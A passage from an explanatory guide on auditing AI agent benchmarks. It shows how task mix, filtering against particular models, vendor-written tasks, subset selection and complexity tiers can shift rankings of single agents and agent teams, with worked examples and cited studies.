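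Yang and Shi point out that a customer reveals information turn by turn, so nobody can divide the job in advance. This fits the explanation for the gap between Finance Agent and Plancraft better than it fits a fixed threshold. An auditor learns more by checking whether agents can work on parts of a task independently than by checking whether a single agent scores below 45% on it.

### Coding tasks are not one type

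On SWE-bench Verified, which consists mainly of bug fixes, most teams came close to the single agent. Teams have more work to divide when they build a whole program. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, gave agents written requirements for 50 recent Python projects and asked them to write each project from scratch. They built three workflows on the same set of tools and ran each with two of Google's models. The table shows the percentage of requirements met.

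| Workflow | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 48.5 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| Developer, then tester | 45.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Designer, then developer, then tester | 22.6 | 32.8 | 27.7 |

The two-agent workflow scored higher than the single agent with Pro but lower with Flash. Adding a designer lowered scores sharply with both models. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer gave the design document more weight than the original requirements and so copied its mistakes into the program. The averages have no margins of error, so the 3-point difference with Flash may be noise, but the designer's effect is too large to dismiss as noise. A benchmark without tasks that require building a project from requirements would miss this effect. The Coding Agent Index, for instance, has no separate task type for them.

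Benchmarks with the same label can contain quite different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, examined 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks, two made up mainly of bug fixes and three of new features. They measured each task's reference patch, the lines that the benchmark's own solution adds and removes.

*Novelty* is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and removed lines. A patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces 50 lines with 50 others scores 0.5. The name is a little misleading, since a long comment counts as much as a new algorithm of the same length.

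*Spread* describes how widely the changes are scattered. One part of it is the share of the project's directories that the patch reaches. The other is how evenly the changed lines are divided among the files, given by

−(1 / log₂ n) × Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where n is the number of files and pₖ is the share of changed lines in file k. If a patch changes 100 lines in two files, a 90/10 split scores about 0.47 and a 50/50 split scores 1. Ten files with equal shares also score 1, so an auditor should look at the number of files as well.

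*Centrality* covers how many connections the changed code has to other parts of the project, how often developers have recently edited the same files, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, the two bug-fixing benchmarks, differed on all three. Design choices partly explain the differences among the feature benchmarks. FeatBench accepts only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench deletes working code for the agent to restore, so nearly all its reference patches consist of additions. FEA-Bench selects changes that add new components and, unlike FeatBench, gives the agent the names and inputs of the functions to write.

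Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six combinations of model and harness on all the tasks, 14,922 runs in total. For all six, successful runs tended to involve patches with lower spread and centrality. The study did not compare single agents with teams, so there is no evidence yet that high spread favours either. The measures can still show whether a benchmark resembles the work that people want done.

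### When no system leads everywhere

A ranking can also depend on which software projects the tasks come from. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 65 tasks built from seven applications, each made up of many small programs that communicate over a network. The researchers deliberately slowed the applications down and asked agents to make them fast again. An agent scores 100 if it removes all the added delay, and 0 if it removes none or breaks a rule. The researchers tested three models in three harnesses, with three runs per task.

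OpenHands with the model GLM had the best overall average, 42.0, but it did not lead on every application. Claude Code with Qwen scored 89.8 on Pitstop, the highest in the results, but 0.0 on Social Network. OpenHands with DeepSeek led on Hotel Reservation with 78.4 but scored 6.3 on Robot Shop. If the designers had chosen more tasks from Pitstop and fewer from Social Network, Claude Code with Qwen would have ranked higher.

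The individual figures are rough because Pitstop supplies only ten tasks and, depending on the configuration, 23% to 51% of all tasks scored zero on one run and above zero on another. Averaged over all tasks and models, the three harnesses scored within about 3 points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So the scores are better evidence that results vary by application than that any particular harness suits Pitstop.

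The experiment also included a tool that measures where a running application spends its time. With this tool, Claude Code with Qwen scored 47.7 overall in a single run, up from an average of 39.4. Its scores rose most on Hotel Reservation and Robot Shop but fell on Pitstop. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that about half of all zero scores came from valid changes that did not make the application faster, often because the agent had worked on the wrong part. A harness with good measuring tools can therefore score higher on tasks of this type, which is fair if the benchmark is presented as a test of performance work but could mislead if it is presented as a test of bug fixing.

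### Labelling the tasks and comparing the mix

An auditor can start by labelling every task with the properties that may make one architecture rank above another. The following questions cover the properties already discussed.

| Property | Question about the task |
| --- | --- |
| Division | Can agents work on separate parts without waiting for each other? |
| Conversation | Does a user supply information while the work is under way? |
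| Scope | Is the job a fix, a change to existing code or a whole new program? |
| Reference patch | What are its spread, novelty and centrality? |
| Guidance | Does the task name the files or functions to write? |
| Measurement | Does the agent need to run the software and find out what is slow? |
| Tools | How many does the agent have to choose from? |

The auditor should label each task from its description and reference solution before seeing which systems succeeded. Deciding whether a task divides into separate parts, for example, takes judgement, so it helps if two people label a sample independently and compare their answers.

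The next step is to compare the benchmark's mix of tasks with the work named in the claim. For a company choosing a coding tool, Shayanfar and colleagues recommend collecting past changes from its own projects and measuring them the same way as the benchmark tasks. They also advise keeping a record of past jobs that have no usable tests. Leaving those out without saying so could make the evaluation easier than the real work. A public leaderboard has no single customer whose work can serve as a reference, but its publisher can say what kind of work the mix is meant to represent.

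In the three-system example, team B solved 45% of the complex tasks and single agent A solved 30%. Half of those tasks might divide into independent parts, and the other half might have steps that depend on each other.

| Complex tasks | A (single agent) | B (team of agents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent parts | 28 | 70 |
| Dependent steps | 32 | 20 |
| Benchmark's mix (half of each) | 30 | 45 |
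| A company's mix (10% independent parts) | 31.6 | 25.0 |

B wins on the benchmark by 15 points but loses by 6.6 on the company's work. Because B leads by 42 points on tasks with independent parts and trails by 12 on the others, the auditor can also calculate that the two systems tie when tasks with independent parts make up 12 / (42 + 12), or about 22%, of the work. B does better overall when the share is higher than that and worse when it is lower. If the estimated share for the intended work is near 22% but could be off by 10 or 20 points, the auditor can't claim that either system is better.

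The publisher should report the results and number of tasks for each type. Three or four broad types are usually more useful than fifteen narrow ones, because a type with only a few tasks gives very uncertain scores. If an important type is missing, the publisher can add tasks of that type or narrow the claim. Even if the right types are included, the designers may have picked tasks within each type that suit one architecture, and tasks of the same type may differ in difficulty.

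## Checking how the tasks were selected, and by whom

Benchmark designers usually have more possible tasks than they can use. They may pick from well-known datasets, discard tasks that current models already solve, or write tasks based on problems from their own work. Any of these methods can favour one architecture, even if nobody intends it.

### Choosing a subset

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on which tasks are averaged. They re-ranked about 55 language models by their scores on different combinations of the eight language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. Many of the models were variants of one design, so some of the wins may have been by tiny margins.

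The researchers found similar instability in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for network designs that process long sequences. BigBird, a variant of the Transformer (the network design behind most current language models), came first overall. When they left out one task, a set of nested list operations called ListOps, BigBird fell to third and a model from outside the top three came first. BigBird scored 36% on ListOps, while Performer, another Transformer variant, scored 18%. BigBird led Performer by 3.6 points when the average included ListOps, but both averaged 59.8% without it.

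A whole set of tasks can also have the same slant. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits Transformers, which can compare every word of one text directly with every word of the other. They did not test this by swapping in other tasks. But they found that every paper with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models used GLUE, so any slant would have affected much of the field.

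### What Long Range Arena measured

Transformers did badly on Long Range Arena, and researchers cited those results as a main reason for developing alternatives. The best known are state-space models, which read a sequence in order and keep a compressed summary of what came before. One of them, S4, averaged a reported 86.1% on the benchmark, compared with 53.7% for the original Transformer.

*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) showed that much of this gap came from the training procedure. Earlier studies had started each model from random weights and trained it only to give the right answers. Amos and colleagues first trained the models to predict missing or upcoming parts of the sequences, using only the benchmark's own training data.

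| Model | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the task data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.8% |
| Larger Transformer, newer position encoding | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

Pretraining cut S4's lead over the larger Transformer from 11.8 points to 0.5. Pretraining takes extra computation, but the researchers found that it still helped a great deal when training with and without it used the same total amount.

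The tasks also favoured some designs. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested networks that could combine information only from nearby positions. On film reviews, a network that saw at most 12 characters to either side of each position scored 90.6%, slightly above the 90.4% of MEGA, then the best model on the benchmark. A task that a model can solve this way is a poor test of long-range ability, and it favours designs that give most weight to nearby elements, as S4 and MEGA do.

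Miralles-González and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they say that short-range networks came close to the best results on every task. On Pathfinder, where a model has to decide whether a dashed line connects two points, their best short-range network scored 72%, while MEGA scored 96% and guessing would score 50%. An auditor could reasonably keep Pathfinder and drop the film reviews.

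### Removing the tasks a model already solves

When models solve most of a benchmark, designers often try to make it harder by running one or more models on the candidate tasks and keeping only the tasks those models fail. This also makes the benchmark unfair to the models used for filtering.

In the three-system example, the single agent A solved 30 of 100 complex tasks and the team B solved 45. Suppose 20 of the tasks A solved were also solved by B. The table shows their scores under different filters, assuming that every system would get the same results on a rerun.

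| Tasks kept | Number of tasks | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| Those A failed | 70 | 0% | 35.7% |
| Those B failed | 55 | 18.2% | 0% |
| Those that A, B or both failed | 80 | 12.5% | 31.3% |

Filtering against B alone reverses the ranking. Dropping only the tasks that both systems solved is safer for comparing A with B, because each loses the same 20 successes. But it can still favour a system that wasn't used in the filtering. The app builder C solved 15 complex tasks, half as many as A. If only five of those were among the 20 that the designers dropped, C would keep ten successes on the remaining 80 tasks and tie with A.

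Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect on four language datasets. They used a filtering method called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. A language model, called the adversary, converts each example into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers each learn to predict the answers from these numbers, using a random part of the training data.
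3. The method removes every example that a large enough share of the classifiers gets right.
4. It repeats the process until a round removes very few examples.

The researchers filtered each dataset with 18 adversaries in turn. Stronger adversaries made the remaining examples harder for nearly all models. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the adversary used the same pretrained model, and none rose.

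Rankings also changed from one adversary to another, even when the adversary was not one of the models being compared. Some of this was probably noise, because on two of the datasets strong filters left all the models within about 10 points of each other, where a few examples could change the order. Filtering also left a larger share of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Agent benchmarks may have a similar problem, since every model will fail a task whose tests are broken, and a filter that keeps only the tasks models fail will keep that one.

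Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, although this costs more and would not remove the excess of disputed examples. Two benchmarks from 2026 used such panels. In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe 362 questions that an agent must answer by searching large collections of workplace documents. They dropped every question that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all answered correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was not on the panel, then came first with 59.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 54.7%.

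To check whether the filter had been unfair, Guo and colleagues gave 102 of the dropped questions to two models from outside the panel, which answered 92.2% and 95.1% correctly. The researchers concluded that the panel favoured no model, and the results mostly support this. Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 17 questions. If the 102 questions were put back and Gemini answered them about as well as those two models, it would gain 94 to 97 correct answers to GPT-5.5's 102, and would still lead by 9 to 12. The filter may therefore have widened the gap, but it probably didn't change which model came first.

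AGORA's construction might also have helped GPT-5.5. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote the questions and later checked which ones were valid. Questions that suit OpenAI's models may have been more likely to pass that check, though nobody has tested this.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) filtered whole groups of tasks instead of single ones. Each group, or "world", is an invented company with its own accounts, and the designers kept the worlds that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. This coarser filter should be less closely fitted to one model's mistakes. Opus 4.8 and Gemini-3.1-Pro came fourth and eighth of the nine models on the leaderboard. An auditor would need the results from the dropped worlds to find out whether the filter lowered their ranks.

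### Tasks written by people with a system to test

People who build a system know which problems it solves and may fill a benchmark with them. Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026) were unusually frank about this risk in *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*. They built three small programs that update business records, pass files between agents and publish maps. They added checks on the data and controls on the order and repetition of steps to each program, then tested each one on 12 scenarios with and without these additions.

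With both additions, each program handled 11 of its 12 scenarios correctly, sometimes by safely refusing the job. The simple versions handled two, two and one correctly. The researchers say they chose the faults because their controls should address them, and that this risks making the benchmark favour their own design. For each program, they also included a scenario that the full version fails, in which the trusted information is itself wrong.

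The experiment is still good evidence that the controls work against these faults. It does not show how much they would help in ordinary use, because only one scenario per program was free of faults. Suppose that the simple map publisher's one success was the fault-free scenario, and that 5% of real jobs have one of the faults from the other 11 scenarios, all equally common. The simple version would then handle 95% of jobs and the full version about 99.5%. That gap is under five points, compared with 83 on the benchmark, and the full version does more work on every normal job.

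Huang and colleagues propose that a reviewer outside the development team should hold a secret set of test cases. Once a secret case has guided a repair, it should move to the public set and a new one should replace it. This would make it harder to tune a system to the test, but the cases would still reflect the authors' preferences unless the reviewer also chose them.

### The case for vendor benchmarks

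Companies that sell coding agents see what developers ask for, so they can write tasks that outsiders can't. CursorBench is the internal benchmark of Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives the benchmark both a task and a working solution.

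Jain argues that public benchmarks contain too much bug fixing and too many puzzles, and that their detailed instructions are unlike real requests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one CursorBench task that consists of an error report and the word "fix". Many CursorBench tasks come from private code, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Jain reports that CursorBench separates the leading models better than public benchmarks do, and that its rankings are closer to how developers rate the models when using them in Cursor.

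These are strong reasons for a Cursor customer to trust the benchmark, but they are weaker for anyone else. The agreement with developers' experience comes from people using Cursor, so it isn't evidence of how a model would do in a terminal tool. Cursor Blame can also trace only code that somebody kept, so the benchmark leaves out requests that engineers gave up on after an agent failed. Jobs that the engineers did without Cursor are missing too. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the jobs that Cursor's agents handled worst.

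Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. This is a fair point about comparisons between outside models, although Anthropic sells some of them and its models hold the first five places on the CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard. Cursor's neutrality is harder to assume when it tests its own model, Composer. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks but beat both on CursorBench when every model used its default settings.

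An auditor would expect this pattern from a benchmark that favours its owner's model, but it would also appear if Composer really is better at the work Cursor's customers do. The current leaderboard is evidence against deliberate favouritism, since Cursor lists Composer 2.5 in 73rd place out of 81 entries, with 27.7%. However, that list has several entries for most models, one for each effort setting, and it includes many newer models. Version 4.0 also added long tasks, so Composer's fall doesn't show whether the earlier version favoured it.

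Readers can also easily mistake copies of a vendor's results for independent confirmation. For example, the scores on Epoch AI's CursorBench page come from Cursor's own leaderboard.

### Which smaller task sets keep the ranking

Designers also drop tasks because running agents is expensive. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested which tasks designers can drop without changing the ranking. The study used published results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations.

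Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task separates agents best when about half of them solve it. If p is the share of agents that solve a task, the information it gives about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 10%. The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks of medium difficulty.

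The next table compares ways of choosing the same number of tasks from a benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the agents rank in the same order on the chosen tasks as on the full benchmark, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Tasks kept | Mean rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Solved by 30–70% of agents | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Even sample across difficulty levels | 0.875 |
| Chosen step by step to predict past scores | 0.842 |
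| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The poor result for the hardest tasks is a reason to be cautious about filters that keep only tasks that strong models fail. When almost every agent fails a task, the few successes may be due more to luck than to ability.

Ndzomga also tested whether the rule works for new harnesses, by choosing tasks without one harness's results and then ranking the agents that used that harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 23 harnesses, the correlation was 0.984 with 39 of the 89 tasks. Random sets of the same size did about as well, so the choice of tasks hardly mattered there. It mattered more on CoreBench Hard, where the rule averaged 0.901 and random sets averaged 0.780. The benchmarks other than Terminal-Bench had only two harnesses each, so they provide little evidence about new harnesses.

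A high correlation can still leave some comparisons wrong. In the tests with a left-out harness, even the best method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order on average. Ndzomga also warns that a sudden jump in ability can make an old selection useless. The study treats the full benchmark's ranking as correct, so a smaller set that reproduces that ranking will also reproduce any bias in it.

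The rule can even hide differences between architectures. Suppose that 90 of 100 earlier agents were single agents and ten were teams. If 10% of the single agents and 90% of the teams solve a task, the overall share is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, and the rule drops it. The rule also drops a task with the opposite results, solved by 90% of the single agents and 10% of the teams, because the overall share is 82%. If the designers calculated the share separately for each architecture and averaged the two, both tasks would have a share of 50% and stay in the benchmark.

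### Leaving out one group at a time

An auditor can test how much a ranking depends on any one source of tasks by removing each source in turn and ranking the systems again. Suppose 40 of the 100 complex tasks in the three-system example came from public projects, 40 from independent specialists and 20 from the company that sells B.

| Source left out | A | B | B's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
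| None | 30.0% | 45.0% | 15.0 |
| Public projects | 26.7% | 50.0% | 23.3 |
| Independent specialists | 28.3% | 55.0% | 26.7 |
| B's vendor | 33.8% | 33.8% | 0 |

B's whole lead comes from its vendor's 20 tasks, of which B solved 18 and A solved three. That is a reason to examine those tasks, but it doesn't prove bias. They may be the only tasks with many parts that agents can work on separately, and the intended users may need such work. The auditor could ask independent specialists to write more tasks of that type. If B leads by a similar margin on the new tasks, it is probably better at this type of work. If the lead disappears, the original tasks probably favoured B in some other way.

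The same method works with tasks grouped by date, by software project or by the filter that the designers used. Each group should be large enough that the auditor learns more from removing it than from removing a few tasks at random.

To form these groups, the auditor needs a record of where each task came from. A useful record gives:

- who wrote the task and whether they sell or develop a system in the ranking
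- the original source, such as a public project or a customer's request
- any model that helped to write the task, its solution or its tests
- every system that the designers used for filtering, with its version, harness and results
- the rule for dropping tasks, and the tasks that it removed.

The tasks dropped by a filter are the part publishers are most likely to leave out, and nobody can measure the filter's effect without them. If they are available, the auditor should check them for faults, run all the systems on the sound ones and compare the rankings with and without those tasks. Otherwise, the publisher should mark the systems used for filtering on the leaderboard, along with any others that use the same models. The publisher should not claim that an unmarked system beats a marked one unless the result also holds on unfiltered tasks.

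## Checking the complexity tiers

The way designers sort tasks into complexity tiers matters most when one architecture leads on easy tasks and another on hard ones. If one system led in every tier, it would rank first with any mix of tiers. In the three-system example, the single agent A leads the team B by 10 points on simple tasks, but B leads by 2 points on medium tasks and 15 on complex ones.

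A benchmark that averages over all its tasks weights each tier by its number of tasks, even if its designers never chose any weights. With 100 simple, 60 medium and 40 complex tasks, the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and A wins. If the designers added 19 complex tasks and the success rates in each tier stayed the same, B would overtake A.

### Trying every weighting

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of the simple, medium and complex tiers, which add up to 1. A's lead over B is then 10w₁ − 2w₂ − 15w₃, so A beats B when

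10w₁ > 2w₂ + 15w₃.

C, the app builder, leads A by 5w₁ − 5w₂ − 15w₃, so it beats A when

w₁ > w₂ + 3w₃.

In this example, C also beats B whenever it beats A.

The possible weightings form a triangle, with each corner giving all the weight to one tier. C wins near the "all simple" corner. The line where C ties with A crosses the two sides that meet there, one halfway along and the other a quarter of the way along, so C's region covers 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the area. The line where A ties with B cuts off a larger triangle at the same corner, covering 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3 of the area, and B wins everywhere outside it. If every weighting is equally likely, B wins 66.7% of them, A wins 20.8%, and C wins 12.5%.

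This apparently strong support for B depends on the choice to treat all weightings as equally likely. That choice makes a benchmark with 90% complex tasks as reasonable as one with 90% simple tasks. An auditor who thinks simple tasks are more common might accept only weightings that count simple tasks at least as much as medium ones, and medium ones at least as much as complex ones.

| Weightings allowed | A wins | B wins | C wins |
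| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 20.8% | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Simple ≥ medium ≥ complex | 43.0% | 7.0% | 50.0% |

B falls from clear favourite to last. The percentages are useful only if the auditor can explain why the allowed weightings fit the work the ranking is meant to represent.

### Crossing curves in real systems

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a pair of agents on 729 tasks in business software. One agent in the pair explored the software and wrote a plan, and the other carried it out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair solved 74.8% of the tasks and the single agent 72.7%. The pair had its largest lead on ERPNext, a program for managing a company's records, where it solved 74.4% of the tasks and the single agent 67.6%.

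Of the 24 ERPNext tasks that the pair solved and the single agent did not, 13 were labelled "hard", meaning that they chained several dependent steps. This suggests that the curves cross, but only if hard tasks make up well under half of the 207 ERPNext tasks. The pair's net gain was about 14 tasks, so it must also have failed about ten that the single agent solved. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the two designs scored 78.8% and 78.7% over all 729 tasks, so an advantage on hard tasks may disappear when the model improves.

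*Astra* (2025) describes a team of agents that speeds up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The team made them 1.32 times as fast on average, and a single agent 1.08 times. The two were about equal on a relatively simple kernel, but the single agent made the most complex one slower because it had written unrepresentative test inputs, which misled it about which parts of the kernel were slow. When a benchmark has only one complex kernel, a single mistake like this can make it look as if the team overtakes the single agent as complexity rises.

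Kim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about complexity, proposing that teams help below about 0.40 on their complexity scale and do worse than a single agent above that. Their results fit this poorly, since every kind of team lost to the single agent on SWE-bench Verified (complexity 0.255) and beat it on Finance Agent (0.407). When designers call a task "complex", they need to explain what makes it complex before an auditor can tell which architecture it favours.

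### How designers define tiers

SWE-bench Verified measures difficulty by human time. Software developers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix and chose one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Only 45 of the 500 tasks fell in the two bands above an hour, so those bands make up just 9% of the overall score. Human time is useful because it doesn't depend on any AI system's results. However, an engineer may spend an hour on repetitive edits that a script can make in seconds, so scores in the longer bands may overstate how well terminal agents handle complex tasks.

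GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, sets its difficulty levels by the number of steps and tools that a human annotator needed. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit on either. These counts depend on how the annotator worked, so a task rated as long may be short for an agent that can replace ten clicks with one command.

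Steps and tools also measure different things. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's average score across three agent frameworks fell from 78.2 to 62.3 as the number of available tools rose from one to seven, but from 82.3 to 51.2 as the number of turns rose by the same amount. Tiers based on turns would therefore favour an architecture that is good at long sequences of work more than tiers based on tools would.

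Some designers define complexity tiers by the number of agents as well as tools. In *OptAgent* (2026), a study of AI for running buildings, 53.9% of the model configurations reached high accuracy on tasks for one agent with one tool, compared with 25.8% on tasks for several agents with several tools. *OptAgent* attributes the drop mainly to the tools. Counting agents is a poor way to define a tier because it assumes that the designers' way of dividing the work is right, which may inflate the scores of agent teams that divide it the same way.

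Patch size is easier to measure. In *Taming Scylla*, Villmow (2026) calls a coding task small if it needs fewer than 100 lines, medium if it needs 100 to 500, and large if it needs 500 to 2,000, but adds that complexity also depends on how much of the codebase an agent has to understand. Line counts alone would put a subtle one-line bug in the bottom tier and a long stretch of routine code in the top one. This may favour app builders, which start from ready-made code, and teams whose members can write separate files in parallel.

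Authors can take all these factors into account when they judge how hard a task is. But authors who work with a single agent every day may call a task hard because that agent struggles with it, which would make other architectures look good on hard tasks.

Past success rates avoid that guesswork but can create a crossing curve out of nothing. Suppose that A and B each solve 60% of a set of tasks, and that success on a task by one says nothing about success by the other. If the designers label the tasks that A failed as hard, and A gets the same results on a rerun, the scores look like this:

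| Tier | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (A solved them) | 100% | 60% |
| Hard (A failed them) | 0% | 60% |

B appears to specialise in hard tasks, although the two systems are equally good. The effect is weaker when the labels come from many earlier systems, but if most of those were single agents, the labels will still tend to make teams look better than they are.

### Tiers that everyone passes or fails

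A tier in which every system succeeds has a *ceiling effect*, and one in which every system fails has a *floor effect*. Neither kind of tier can show a difference between architectures. If such a tier has half the weight in the overall score, it halves every gap between systems, so real differences become harder to distinguish from noise.

Villmow gives a small example of a ceiling. The task was to write a program that prints "Hello, World!", and seven configurations of Claude Code attempted it once each. They ranged from a minimal prompt to a setup with every available tool and agent switched on. All seven scored between 0.943 and 0.983 out of 1, although the most expensive cost 3.8 times as much as the cheapest. Villmow ran the task to check that the test software worked, and it is too easy to show whether extra agents help with real work. (Villmow calls the seven configurations "tiers",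 but they are tiers of agent design, not of task difficulty.)

The AssetOpsBench challenge, a 2025 competition on industrial maintenance, showed a floor effect as well as a ceiling effect. Its public and hidden phases each had 11 equally weighted tasks. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report that four teams tied for first place on the public planning leaderboard with 72.73%, or eight tasks out of 11. A team would get that score by solving everything except the three hardest tasks, which hardly any run completed. One of the tied entries was essentially the organisers' starter template, and another had a prompt 12 times as long. On the hidden tasks, the entry with the longer prompt solved seven and the template entry solved six.

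The tasks also differed greatly in how much work they took. The average run used 373,000 tokens on the most demanding task and 20,000 on the least demanding, an 18-fold difference, yet each task counted for an eleventh of its phase's score. Patel and colleagues suggest giving difficult tasks more weight or publishing the results for each task.

Publishing the results is safer, because tokens are a misleading measure of difficulty. Tasks that needed several agents used 63,000 tokens on average, compared with 244,000 for single-agent tasks about maintenance work orders, but they took longer to run (203 seconds compared with 145). Tiers based on tokens would label the multi-agent tasks as fairly easy, even though they would be in the top tier by running time.

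### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about complexity levels concerns models rather than agents. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with closely related models that answer directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

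The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time, and analysed 25 answers per model at each size. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models led on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on the largest ones. A benchmark's ranking of the two kinds would therefore depend on which sizes its designers included.

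Critics objected mainly to the claim about the largest puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made four points:

- A full Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so 13 disks need roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit. Some models also stopped early and said that the pattern continued.
- River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people in a small boat, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that the researchers used. They had counted these puzzles as failures.
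- Models did very well on 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, although the test had few trials.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while a shorter puzzle can require much more searching.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of this. In a revised version, they removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Lawsen agrees that the failures came well before the token limit, but attributes them to models cutting their answers short.

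The unsolvable puzzles and the output limit therefore explain only part of the collapse. They also don't explain why the two kinds of model change rank between small and medium puzzles, since both problems affect sizes at which both kinds of model had already failed.

Lawsen's point about difficulty still matters when drawing tiers. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of completing L moves is pᴸ. With p = 0.99, that chance is 73% for five disks (31 moves) but 8% for eight disks (255 moves). Adding three disks can turn a good score into near-total failure even if the model is just as reliable on every move. Compounding errors are not the whole explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at 31 moves, so if its reliability had stayed the same, its first error with eight disks would usually have come much later than move 40.

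### What later models do

A model that plays one move at a time doesn't have to write out a long solution. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave a model a tool that made one Tower of Hanoi move and returned the result. This did not delay the collapse, which is further evidence against output length as the main cause.

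A tool that runs code has a much larger effect. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models still collapsed on problems with many dependent steps when they had no tools, but were far more stable when they could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately left tools out to test the models' own reasoning. That is reasonable for a claim about models, but a collapse without tools is weak evidence about coding agents, which can normally run code.

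*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) tested six models without code execution on nine puzzles, each with at least five complexity levels. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, both well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both also failed at some of the higher levels. Stronger models have come out since, so the levels where these models failed don't show current limits.

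The models' ranking also changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro was the best overall, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 of Tower of Hanoi. Utsho and colleagues meant each level to be about equally hard in every puzzle, but all six models solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube, while only two solved even the first level of Sudoku. An average for "level 3" would therefore combine a puzzle that every model solved with one that most or all of them failed.

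### Testing the tiers

An auditor can start by ranking the systems within each tier and counting the tasks in each. In the three-system example, C leads on simple tasks and B leads on the other two tiers. A comes second in all three tiers but wins overall with weights of 50/30/20.

The next test is to leave out one tier at a time and scale the remaining weights so that they add up to 100%.

| Tier left out | A | B | C | Winner |
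| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
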